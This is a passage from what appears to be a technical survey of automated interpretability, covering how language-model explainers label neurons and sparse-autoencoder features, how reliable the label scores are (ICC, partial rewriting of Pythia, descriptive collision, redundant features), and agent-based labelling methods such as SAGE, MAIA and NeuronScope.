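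To compare these labels with human ones, Choi and colleagues had four people try the task and chose the best, who was one of the researchers, to label 100 random neurons. This person could check labels against the simulator and revise them. On fresh texts, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and the human labels 0.55. With a larger simulator that had not been fine-tuned, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic labels scored higher with both simulators, but scores depend so much on the simulator that 0.61 can't be compared with OpenAI's averages for GPT-2 XL. The person also made only three attempts per neuron on average, compared with the explainer's 25. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between wording and activations that people would not recognise.

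Independence made a project of this size fairly easy to organise. Scoring took 2,891 GPU hours, which eight machines with eight GPUs each can finish in about 45 hours, and more machines would shorten this. If a request fails, only that label has to be redone. Someone who finds a better label for one neuron can replace the old one without checking whether other labels relied on it. Every label gets a score from the same procedure, so users can filter out the poor ones.

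Perhaps the greatest practical benefit is that the catalogue exists before anyone has a question, whereas joint methods that start from one prompt must redo their labelling for each new question. Transluce built an interface in which a user investigating a strange answer can search the labels, group the neurons involved and change their activations. Using it, the researchers noticed "bible" neurons that were active on examples with no connection to the Bible, and they suggest superposition as one possible cause.

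### Labelling a feature from its vector

The methods so far all collect texts that activate a unit. A newer approach trains a language model to label a feature directly from its direction, the list of numbers that defines it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with features from Llama 3.1 8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They inserted a feature's direction where the numbers for a word would normally enter the model, asked for a description, and trained the model to reproduce the label on Neuronpedia, the online catalogue. They tested it on 1,550 features not used in training. A judge model rated how well the descriptions matched the Neuronpedia labels, and the scores below are out of 100.

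| Source of the label | Match with Neuronpedia | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| The Neuronpedia labels themselves | 100 | 43.3 |

Li and colleagues take these results as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. A model nearly nine times larger did no better, and it only got this close because they had first trained a mapping from the small model's activations to its own. With a mapping that started from random values, it matched Neuronpedia at 63.9. But Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, labelled Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself did. Similar internal representations therefore seem to be enough, and Li and colleagues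 explain the pattern the same way. With only 0.8% of the training features, the model reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure.

The row for the most similar training feature shows the result of copying a label from a neighbour. The fine-tuned models do much better, and they still label each feature independently because they receive only that feature's direction when they write its label. But they were trained on the labels of thousands of other features, so a recurring mistake in the Neuronpedia labels could reappear throughout a new catalogue.

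In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to correct such mistakes using the model's real activations. They also start by training an explainer on Neuronpedia labels. The explainer then writes several labels for a new feature, a second model writes texts to fit each label, and the researchers measure how strongly the texts activate the feature. The label whose texts activate it most becomes the preferred answer, and a plausible label whose texts activate it clearly less becomes the rejected answer. The researchers use direct preference optimisation, a standard technique, to train the explainer to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, then repeat the process with the improved explainer.

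Across six combinations of model and layer, between 27% and 58% of the texts written from SAEExplainer's labels activated the labelled feature, compared with 16% to 38% for Neuronpedia's default labels. SAEExplainer also beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all six, and it gave near-identical labels to clearly different features less often. For one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5's label described third-person verbs ending in "-s", and a text written to fit it produced an activation of 0. SAEExplainer's label described film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text written to fit it produced an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest value Neuronpedia had stored.

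That comparison favours SAEExplainer somewhat, since its training rewards much the same ability. The reward also uses only the highest activation among the texts written for a label, so if a feature has two triggers, a label that names only one can still get the maximum reward. The "Hates" feature may respond to the word anywhere, not just in film titles, and the reward would not show this.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives the explainer no information about the feature except its decoder direction. The researchers add this direction to the activations in an intermediate layer of a Gemma 3 model and train only the layers after it. The largest model's labels, after training on 48,000 labelled features, agreed with Neuronpedia's on 52.3% of a broad sample of unseen features. Agreement was 1.6% before training and 36.4% after 1,500 examples. It was lower for features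 from later layers, falling from 48.1% in layer 16 to 24.5% in layer 53 when both explainers were trained on 12,000 examples. One likely reason is that fewer layers remain after the insertion point to turn the direction into words.

Without further training, the same explainer also labelled features from a smaller dictionary for the same layer, with 64.4% agreement with Neuronpedia on a comparable sample. This could spare researchers much of the relabelling after they train a new dictionary. In a few selected cases, Meng and colleagues inserted two directions at once. Inserting a feature for exhaustion together with one for deadlines produced "deadlines and exhaustion", which suggests that a trained explainer might be able to label groups of features as well as single ones. Agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't prove that a label is correct, though. For a feature whose strongest activations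 were always on "forever", the Neuronpedia label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", whereas SAEVerbalizer gave "forever".

### How far to trust the scores

A score that varies with arbitrary choices can't tell users which labels to trust. van der Ben and colleagues tested this on about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed the collection of texts, the random draw of activating texts from it, the explainer, or the wording of the label, and scored the features again. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation:

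ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If the variance between features is 0.01 and the variance between repeated scores for the same feature is 0.03, the ICC is 0.25. They call any ICC below 0.5 poor. Each cell in the table gives the result for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What they changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
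| Random draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable score overall, and fuzzing was poor throughout. A feature's simulation score on one draw of texts was almost useless for predicting its score on another. Out of 250 features, the ten best on each of two draws had about as many in common as expected by chance, which is fewer than one. Averages were much steadier, and Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts. Independent labelling is attractive partly because it allows scores to be compared across units, but these results support such comparisons far more for large groups of features than for individual ones.

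Even comparisons of averages need care when the groups are similar. The random draw of texts accounted for 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. If two papers report different scores for two autoencoder designs, the difference may come more from the texts than from the designs.

There are reasons not to take the lowest figures at face value. The ICC also falls when features are about equally easy to label, because there is then little real difference between them to detect. A feature for program code may reasonably score worse on Wikipedia, although scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text. The experiments used one layer per model and one judge, and van der Ben and colleagues do not claim that the results hold for other layers or judges.

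Unstable scores are a particular problem for methods that keep the best of many labels, since some labels will score highest by chance. Choi and colleagues checked this on 100 neurons and found that scores fell by only 0.04 on average on new texts. They scored labels mainly on each neuron's top 20 texts instead of a random sample, which probably makes the scores more repeatable but leaves out weaker activations.

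Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the scoring on several draws before reaching conclusions. They suggest a minimum ICC of 0.5 and an overlap between the top features of at least twice the chance level. They also want papers to report the text collection, how many texts they used and how they chose them, the number of draws, and the exact explainer. Checking that the labels keep the same meaning from run to run is not enough, because in their experiments the labels stayed similar while the scores changed.

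A repeatable score could still measure the wrong thing. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can score about as well as those trained on real models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). This is probably because even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can pick out individual words, which are easy to label. EleutherAI found that a substantial share of the features it sampled from GPT-2's early layers fire on particular tokens regardless of context. A label such as "the word river" could be accurate even for a network that has learned nothing. Scoring a randomised copy of the model alongside the real one would show how much of the score comes from the text alone.

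## Testing independent labels as a set

The scores described so far test each label against only one unit's activations, so a label can score well yet be of little use alongside thousands of others. Small errors may add up until the labels together no longer describe what a layer does. Many units may also share a label, which then doesn't identify any of them.

### Replacing activations with predictions from labels

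Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested a complete set of labels by running a model on them. They took Pythia 160M, a small open model, and trained a transcoder with 32,768 features to imitate the feedforward part of its sixth layer:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

W₁ and b₁ give every feature a value. TopK keeps the 32 largest values and sets the others to zero. W₂ contains the list of numbers that each feature adds to the output. W_skip is a direct linear path from input to output, which makes the imitation more accurate.

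EleutherAI's pipeline labelled the features independently. Paulo and Belrose then replaced the part of the transcoder that calculates feature activations with a simulator, Llama 3 8B. They kept W₂ and put the modified transcoder back into Pythia. If the labels precisely describe when each feature fires, Pythia should predict the next token about as well as it does with the original transcoder.

The simulator handles one feature and one token at a time. It reads a label and a passage, and rates how well the last token fits the label from 0 to 9. As the prediction, Paulo and Belrose used the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the simulator's probability for each. If the probabilities were 0.7 for a rating of 0, 0.2 for 1 and 0.1 for 5, the prediction would be 0.7. Each passage needs 32,768 predictions, so the 10,000 passages in the main test needed about 328 million.

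The raw predictions were badly calibrated, with high values several orders of magnitude too common. Paulo and Belrose corrected this with quantile normalisation, which they applied to each feature separately:

a′ = Q(F(r))

Here r is the simulator's prediction, F(r) is the share of the feature's predictions that are no higher than r, and Q gives the value at the same rank among the feature's true activations. A prediction in the top 1% becomes an activation in the top 1%. The predictions stay in the same order, but most become zero. Since 32 of the 32,768 features are active on each token, the average feature fires on about 0.1% of tokens, so only about ten of its 10,000 predictions stay above zero.

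Ten predictions are a small sample for setting a cut-off. Calculating the true activations takes little compute, so Paulo and Belrose could use ten million tokens for Q, but the compute needed for simulation limited them to 10,000 passages for F. The results were much worse with 1,000 passages, where the average feature keeps only about one prediction.

They also tried partial replacement, in which some features have simulated activations and the rest keep their true ones. They replaced either randomly chosen features or those with the highest detection scores. For comparison, they set the same fraction of features to zero.

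### The effect on Pythia's predictions

| Activations used in layer six | How well Pythia predicted the next token |
|---|---|
| True activations of the transcoder | Like Pythia after about 25% of its training |
| All simulated, calibrated on ten million tokens | Like Pythia after 10–15% of its training, and about the same as with the layer's output set to zero |
| All simulated, not calibrated | Like a model that had barely begun training |
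| All simulated, calibrated on the test passages | Better than with the layer's output set to zero |

The calibrated simulator did only slightly better than one that ignored the labels and always predicted zero would have done, whatever fraction of the features Paulo and Belrose replaced, even when they chose the features with the best labels. When they chose features at random, the simulated activations did more damage than zeros. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of the same layer gave similar results.

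The last row of the table is more encouraging, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Paulo and Belrose based that calibration on the true activations from the test passages, so it uses information about how often and how strongly each feature fires there, though not on which tokens. If a feature never fires on those passages, its target distribution is all zeros, and calibration removes all its false activations. The labels seem to contain some useful information once the simulator's errors in frequency are corrected. Paulo and Belrose expect that calibrating on about 100,000 simulated passages would bring a similar improvement without using the test passages, but they lacked the budget to check.

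Features with high individual detection scores also had more accurate simulated activations, and replacing a set of these features did less harm than replacing a set of random ones. The scores identified the better labels, but even these labels were not good enough.

### How small errors add up

Paulo and Belrose blame the result mainly on low specificity, the share of inactive features that the simulator correctly treats as inactive. On any one token, 32 features are active and 32,736 are not, so

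false activations = 32,736 × (1 − specificity)

At 99% specificity, this gives 327 false activations (Paulo and Belrose round it to 320), about ten times the number of true ones. The last column below generously assumes that the simulator also finds all 32 active features.

| Specificity | False activations per token | Share of predicted activations that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
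| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

Paulo and Belrose measured an average specificity of around 80%, so before calibration the simulated layer had thousands of features wrongly predicted to be active. TopK can still cut the predictions down to 32, but with so many false candidates those are unlikely to be the right 32. Calibration removes most of the false activations but also many of the true ones, so the simulated layer then missed too many active features.

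At this level of accuracy, a label can still look good when tested alone. In detection scoring, a judge with 80% specificity that also recognised every activating text would have a balanced accuracy of 90%. EleutherAI's version of the test has more activating than non-activating texts, but a real token has about 1,000 inactive features for every active one. At that ratio, the same error rate would produce far more false positives than true positives.

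The experiment is good evidence that small errors in independent labels add up, but it isn't direct evidence that the labels failed because they left out interactions between features. The simulator only had to predict activations from text, and W₂ then converted them into outputs as before. A set of independent labels could therefore pass without mentioning any interactions, if each label was precise enough. As with a high ablation score, passing would not show that the labels describe what the features do downstream, because W₂ supplies that information.

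The simulator may also be partly responsible for the poor result. Llama 3 8B is fairly weak at interpreting labels, and its mistakes make the labels look worse. Repeating the test with the same labels and a stronger simulator would help to separate simulator errors from bad labels, though making 328 million predictions with a large model would take far more compute. Paulo and Belrose also tested only one layer of one small model. They considered replacing every feedforward layer but expected that this would make the model unusable.

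They suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar features, so that it can pick out the details that distinguish them. This would still be independent labelling, because the explainer could compare texts that activate feature A with texts that activate feature B without knowing the label for B.

Similar features are a particular problem for the simulator when they share a label. Suppose 100 features have the label "plural nouns" and only three of them fire on the word "teachers". The simulator gets the same label and text for each feature, so it gives all 100 the same rating. Without calibration, it either wrongly activates 97 features or misses the three that should be active.

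### One label for many features

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined a public collection of 722 features with human-written labels, taken from sparse autoencoders for Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 593 features (82%) share their label with at least one other. The collection has only 235 different labels, and the most common, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features.

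McCann calls this descriptive collision and describes it as the reverse of polysemanticity, with several units sharing one description. "Plural nouns" might be an accurate label for each of the 101 features, but a reader couldn't use it to tell them apart.

To measure how well a set of labels identifies features, McCann uses descriptive resolution, which is the mutual information between a feature and its label. Pick one of N features at random and tell somebody only its label. The resolution is how much the label reduces that person's uncertainty about which feature it is:

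I(F; A) = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

F is the feature, A is its label, and nₐ is the number of features with label a. The sum is over the distinct labels. Resolution is measured in bits, and one bit halves a list of equally likely candidates. With eight features, identifying one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If four of them have unique labels and the other four share one, then half the time the label leaves four candidates, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is 1 bit, so the resolution is 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

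For the 722 features, identifying one takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.50 bits. After reading the label, 2.85 bits of uncertainty remain on average:

9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits

The labels therefore provide 70% of the information needed to identify a feature. The remaining 2.85 bits are the uncertainty in a choice among about seven equally likely features. The label "Plural nouns" alone contributes (101/722) × log₂ 101 ≈ 0.93 bits, almost a third of that uncertainty.

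### How far the 82% can be generalised

The collection is a poor guide to how often labels collide in a whole dictionary. Its features come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which labelled only features that mattered for a few selected tasks. Four of these tasks tested subject-verb agreement, in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The researchers used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", which differ only in the number of the subject. They estimated how much the model's preference between "is" and "are" would change if a feature took the value it had on the other input, and kept the features with large effects. This method selects features that are sensitive to grammatical number, which helps explain why many of them were labelled "plural nouns".

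The other tasks were a classifier that separated professors from nurses and two behaviours of Pythia 70M: continuing a number sequence and predicting "to" before a verb. The classifier's training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so many features in its circuit respond to gender. Of the 15 most common labels in McCann's list, 13 concern singular or plural words, and the other two are "she" and "he". A random sample of features would probably have far fewer collisions. But anyone who studies a circuit is looking at a selected set much like this one, and may see a similar rate.

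Marks and colleagues warn that labels may vary with the annotator and the task. For a diagram of how a model chooses a verb, it matters more that a feature responds to plural nouns than that it does so mostly in algebra texts. The annotators sometimes recorded such details in a separate notes field. Features labelled "plural nouns" have notes about scientific contexts, several languages and particular positions in a sentence. McCann's calculation uses only the labels, so it understates what the annotators knew. Other people might also have written "plural nouns" less often. An earlier version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that volunteers who described features often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked the grammar.

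McCann's counts also have some problems. McCann gives 470 features for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, with one duplicate. That makes 746, which is 24 more than the 722 in the analysis, but the difference is too small to change the overall findings. McCann also writes that the "plural nouns" features span 18 layers, but according to the caption to the list of common labels, 18 is the number of combinations of a layer and a component, such as the attention part of layer 3. The features therefore probably come from fewer than 18 layers.

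More importantly, the calculation pools two models and many locations within them, although a researcher reading a label normally knows the feature's model and layer. Knowing which of the 18 locations a "plural nouns" feature comes from would remove at most log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 of the 6.7 bits of uncertainty. At least 2.5 bits would remain, equivalent to between five and six equally likely features, so knowing the location helps a great deal but doesn't eliminate the collisions.

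McCann expects collisions to be at least as common among labels written by language models but did not test this. If only identical wording counts, as in McCann's definition, they seem likely to be less common, because language models tend to write longer and more varied descriptions. But labels with different wording can still mean the same thing. McCann counts the human labels "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" as three. He and colleagues found that automatic explainers give near-identical labels to clearly different features. A better estimate would come from automatically labelling a random sample of features from one layer and grouping the labels by meaning.

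Shared labels are sometimes harmless. Marks and colleagues used the professor and nurse circuit to make the classifier less dependent on gender. They inspected the 67 features of the Pythia circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to a person's profession, and removed them. On biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated, the classifier's accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. To decide which features to remove, it was enough to know that a feature concerned gender, without distinguishing one "she" feature from another. Shared labels matter more for claims about a particular feature, such as "the model uses the plural-noun feature here", when the model has many plural-noun features.

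### Scoring labels against similar features

A detection score uses one feature's label and that feature's activations, so it can't penalise a label for fitting other features equally well. McCann proves a narrow version of this, that two features with the same label must get the same score if they fire on exactly the same test texts. Real features rarely match so closely, but the wider point doesn't depend on the proof. "Plural nouns" could score 0.95 on detection for all 101 features. An explainer trained to maximise such scores might learn to give safe, general labels.

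McCann's main proposal is discrimination scoring, which tests whether a label distinguishes its feature from the most similar ones. It works as follows:

1. For feature f, find the k features whose activations overlap with it most. The overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of texts on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does.
2. For each of these neighbours, g, choose m pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates f but not g, and the other activates g but not f.
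3. Give a judge model the label of f and ask how likely f is to fire on each text.
4. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the text that activates f.

Suppose f fires on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in biology. A judge given the label "plural nouns" has no reason to prefer either text, so the score should be about 0.5 if ties count as half. Given the label "plural nouns in algebra", the judge should prefer the algebra text nearly every time. The method can't compare f with a neighbour that fires on every text that activates f, because no text would activate f without the neighbour.

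With k = 8 and m = 4 there are 32 pairs, and McCann estimates that discrimination costs roughly 32 times as much as a single detection score. That seems too high if detection works as it does in EleutherAI's pipeline, where the judge reads texts in batches and needs 14 calls per feature. Discrimination requires two judgements per pair, or 64 calls in all, which is less than five times as many. Even at 32 times EleutherAI's price for detection with GPT-4o mini, scoring a million features would cost $4,000, slightly less than simulation.

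Finding the neighbours takes some extra computation but doesn't need a language model. Two features can overlap only if they fire together, so only pairs that are active on the same token need to be counted. With 32 features active on a token, there are 496 such pairs, compared with 537 million possible pairs in a dictionary of 32,768 features.

Discrimination scoring uses the activations of other features but not their labels. A researcher could write 20 candidate labels for f, keep the one with the highest discrimination score, and do this for every feature in parallel. This could make labels more distinctive while still labelling each feature independently. McCann has proposed the method but has no results for it. It is still unknown whether short labels can express the differences between close neighbours.

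McCann also suggests a correction that takes less compute. It divides a label's detection score by the number of features that have the same label, so a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns", shared by 101 features, would fall to 0.95 / 101 ≈ 0.009. This makes the scoring joint, since changing one feature's label can change the scores of others. Suppose two features share a label with a detection score of 0.9. Each gets 0.45 after the correction, for a total of 0.9. If one takes a unique label that scores 0.6, the total rises to 1.5. But an explainer could avoid the penalty just as easily by changing one feature's label from "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural", which would add no information. To be of much use, the correction would have to compare the labels' meanings rather than their wording.

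### Redundant features

Some features may share a label because they do the same job. McCann acknowledges this and gives the example of a concept that a model represents in several layers. In that case, the repeated label reflects something true about the model, and forcing the explainer to find a difference could make the labels worse.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, looked for redundancy in the features themselves by comparing their decoder directions in more than 600 sparse autoencoders. They counted two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. In the median autoencoder, the most active quarter of features, measured by their average share of the total activation on each input, had 1.64 times the average number of redundant partners. A cosine similarity of 0.7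 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so not every such pair is a duplicate, but Zhang and Wang also tried thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

Labels based on activations can hide this kind of redundancy. In an autoencoder for Pythia 160M, one feature fires on "the", and another fires on possessive words such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample of text but only seven times together, a Jaccard similarity of

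7 / (316 + 57 − 7) ≈ 0.02

Their decoder directions, however, have a cosine similarity of 0.74. To see whether the features have similar effects, Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both additions raised the logit of the same target word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their effects across the prompts were very similar. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, because the autoencoder seems to have split one direction between features that fire in different contexts.

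An explainer that worked from activations would probably label one feature "the" and the other "possessives". Both labels would be accurate and distinct, and both might do well on discrimination scoring. But a reader couldn't tell from them that the two features have nearly the same effect on the output. A reader who ablated the feature for "the" and saw little change in a sentence with "whose" might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use that direction there.

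Among pairs of features with similar decoder directions, Zhang and Wang found that 21.5% fire in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one feature fires mostly where the other does, which discrimination scoring handles badly. Features with more similar directions tend to have more similar labels, but the correlation is only 0.42. Some of McCann's collisions may therefore come from real redundancy, but shared labels are not a reliable way to find it. Comparing decoder directions is more direct. An independent method could also include a feature's nearest neighbours in the evidence for its label.

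Zhang and Wang also found that labels were slightly less accurate for the most active features. They gave a judge a feature's label and three texts, on which the feature had low, medium and high activation, and asked it to put the texts in order of activation. The judge succeeded 61.8% of the time for the most active quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The gap is small, and two of the seven types of autoencoder did not show it clearly. Still, a plain average over features gives a rarely used feature as much weight as one that contributes to nearly every token. When a set of labels is meant to describe a whole layer, it would make sense to give the more active features more weight.

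### Choosing annotations jointly

A more ambitious approach is to choose all the labels for how well they work together. Paulo and Belrose relate their experiment to imitative generalisation, a proposal that they credit to Barnes (2021), in which a network and its annotations are optimised jointly. Let z be a network together with notes on what its parts do, and D a set of examples with known answers. The aim is to find

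the z with the highest log P(z) + log P(D | z)

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the network and its notes before seeing the examples. P(D | z) is how likely that person would consider the known answers when given the annotated network. There would be too many versions of z for people to judge each one, so the proposal is to train models to imitate their judgements.

Suppose a network has to recognise dog breeds, and every husky in its training photographs is standing on snow. A unit that detects snow could be labelled "husky", and the label would fit its activations on those photographs perfectly. But a person who could see the rest of the annotated network would notice that the unit for white ground influences the "husky" unit, while the units for pointed ears, thick fur and tails do not. They would find this combination implausible, and P(z) would be low. No score for a single unit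 can detect the problem, because it lies in how the label fits with the labels and connections around it.

This is joint labelling, because log P(z) depends on many labels at once. Unlike the labelling methods described so far, the proposal can change the network's weights as well as the notes. If a unit had no sensible description, the search could favour a different network whose units did.

Partial rewriting measures how well a set of labels reproduces a model's behaviour, which loosely resembles P(D | z), but it doesn't include the judgement of plausibility. In principle, researchers could use its loss to choose between whole sets of labels. However, scoring each set would take 328 million predictions for one layer and 10,000 passages, so they could compare very few.

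The search is also difficult because text has no gradient to show which change of wording would improve the result, and because nobody could read notes on millions of units to judge whether they fit together. Under the proposal, AI systems could help people with the reading. Even with that help, it is unclear whether notes of any reasonable length could express everything a large network has learned.

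## Spending several rounds on each neuron

Choosing thousands of labels jointly currently takes too much computation to be practical. Researchers can instead spend the extra computation on each neuron separately. They propose a label, choose or write inputs that test it, record the neuron's activations on them, and revise the label. They can still work on all the neurons in parallel. OpenAI's revision against counterexamples was a short version of this process.

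### Agents that choose their own inputs

A real neuron comes with no correct description to check a label against, so Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions with known behaviour for *FIND*. Some imitate neurons. One of these returns a high number for words connected with plants and a low number for other words, and 60 respond to either of two concepts, as a polysemantic neuron might. Other functions have exceptions, such as one that gives the capital of a country but returns "undefined" for countries in South America.

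An agent is a language model that runs its own experiments. It tries inputs of its choice, reads the outputs and updates its description. In one test, agents did better than methods that received a fixed set of inputs, but the best agent still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Descriptions tended to capture the general rule and miss local details. Newer models would probably do better, but any agent will miss an exception if it never tries the relevant inputs. For example, if a function treats South American countries differently, an agent that tries only Japan and Germany won't discover this.

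MAIA, a 2024 agent from some of the same researchers, works on neurons in image models. It can retrieve the images that activate a neuron most, generate new ones from a text prompt, edit images, and measure the neuron's activation on any of them. If the top images all show dogs on grass, the agent can remove the dogs and check whether the activation falls. The original code ran on a version of GPT-4 with vision, according to *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025). *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA and prompts the agent to conclude after 25 rounds.

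### One feature in SAGE

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, apply the approach to features of language models, with GPT-5 in every role. For each feature, SAGE goes through these steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten texts with the highest activations and writes four hypotheses, at least one of them about what should not activate the feature.
2. For each hypothesis, it writes a short text as a test.
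3. The subject model processes the text, and SAGE records the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different test.
5. A final review looks for gaps and can ask for more tests, up to three times. GPT-5 then combines the accepted hypotheses into a label.

Neuronpedia's single-pass procedure labelled one of the features, from a transcoder for layer 23 of Qwen3 4B, as English negative contractions with "n't". The feature had zero activation in SAGE's second test, which contained "won't", and in its tenth, which contained "don't". SAGE's final label covers only the "'t" that follows "can". For a feature of Gemma 2 2B, the tests showed that it fires on locks in Python, C++ and Java code but not on "He turned the lock on the door."

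SAGE can also accept several hypotheses for one feature. For another Qwen feature, it accepted two, the word "amnesty" and a few words such as "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". The tests ruled out "Amsterdam" and "hamster".

Han and colleagues used two scores. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the label, that bring the feature to at least half its highest activation in the original ten texts. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score on other texts. The table shows averages over four layers. GPT-5 wrote the labels for both methods.

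| Subject model | Generative accuracy, single pass | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, single pass | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The large gains are in generative accuracy, which favours narrow labels. If a feature fired on both "can't" and "won't", the label "can't" could still get a perfect score, because every sentence written from it would activate the feature. Predictive accuracy, which can reveal such omissions, rose much less. The samples are also small, with ten features in each of the 12 layers, and van der Ben and colleagues found that simulation scores for single features are unstable. Still, generative accuracy rose in every layer, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance.

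### Separating several meanings

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) writes a separate label for each of a neuron's meanings. GPT-4o first drafts long explanations from texts that strongly activate the neuron, then splits them into sentences that each state one condition. NeuronScope embeds and clusters these sentences, and takes the one nearest the centre of each cluster as a first label. GPT-4o then refines each label for up to five rounds. In each round it writes eight versions, and a simulator picks the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

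The clustering is meant to separate a neuron's activations by meaning, but it uses only sentences about those activations. One meaning can therefore get several labels if GPT-4o phrases it in several ways, and another can get no label. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, the drafts mentioned calculation, the beginnings of comments in code, and faulty code. Three of the six final labels concern comments or the "#" symbol, and none mentions calculation. Another neuron in that layer got three labels: the town name "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and any town in the world. These look more like three levels of generality than three meanings. Instead of clustering descriptions, CircuitLens groups a feature's inputs by the circuit that activated the feature.

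NeuronScope found about five meanings per neuron in Llama and two to three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, but overlaps like these probably inflate the counts. Refinement raised the average simulation score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. This gain was measured against the same clusters before refinement, so it supports refining labels but not splitting them. Choosing the best of many candidates can also inflate scores, and the drop of 0.04 that Choi and colleagues saw on new texts is nearly as large as the smallest gains here.

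For image models, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* clusters the inputs themselves. It first skips neurons with no clear preference, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median. For each remaining neuron, it crops the top 20 images to the most active region, groups the crops by visual similarity, and matches each group with two concepts from a fixed list. An image generator then makes pictures of each concept, and the activation rate is the share of these pictures that bring the neuron into the top 1% of its usual range. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 98% and "small round beards" only 26%, although both concepts had been matched to the neuron's top images.

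On the image classifier ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that also uses a fixed list but doesn't test its labels. Some of that difference arises because the procedure discards every concept below the initial average, then recalculates the average. Without the verification step, but with the unclear neurons still removed, the rate was 73%. The method also depends on realistic test images. For a classifier of satellite photographs, which the generator imitates poorly, the rate fell to 75%.

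### Labels for the whole activation range

SAGE, NeuronScope and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* all take their first hypotheses from the inputs that activate a neuron most. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect those inputs account for. Oikarinen and Weng removed each neuron of ResNet-50 in turn and recorded the change in its accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. They then added up the absolute changes for the images with the highest activations and divided by the total for all images.

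| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

MILAN bases its descriptions on the top 15 images. Each has nearly nine times the effect of an average image, but there are so few that together they account for very little of the neuron's total effect. That total includes thousands of tiny changes that may not matter to anyone studying the neuron. Even so, a label that is right only for the top 15 images leaves out nearly everything the neuron does.

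Their remedy is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The label gives a predicted activation for any image x:

s(x) = 3 × P(dog | x) + 2 × P(cat | x)

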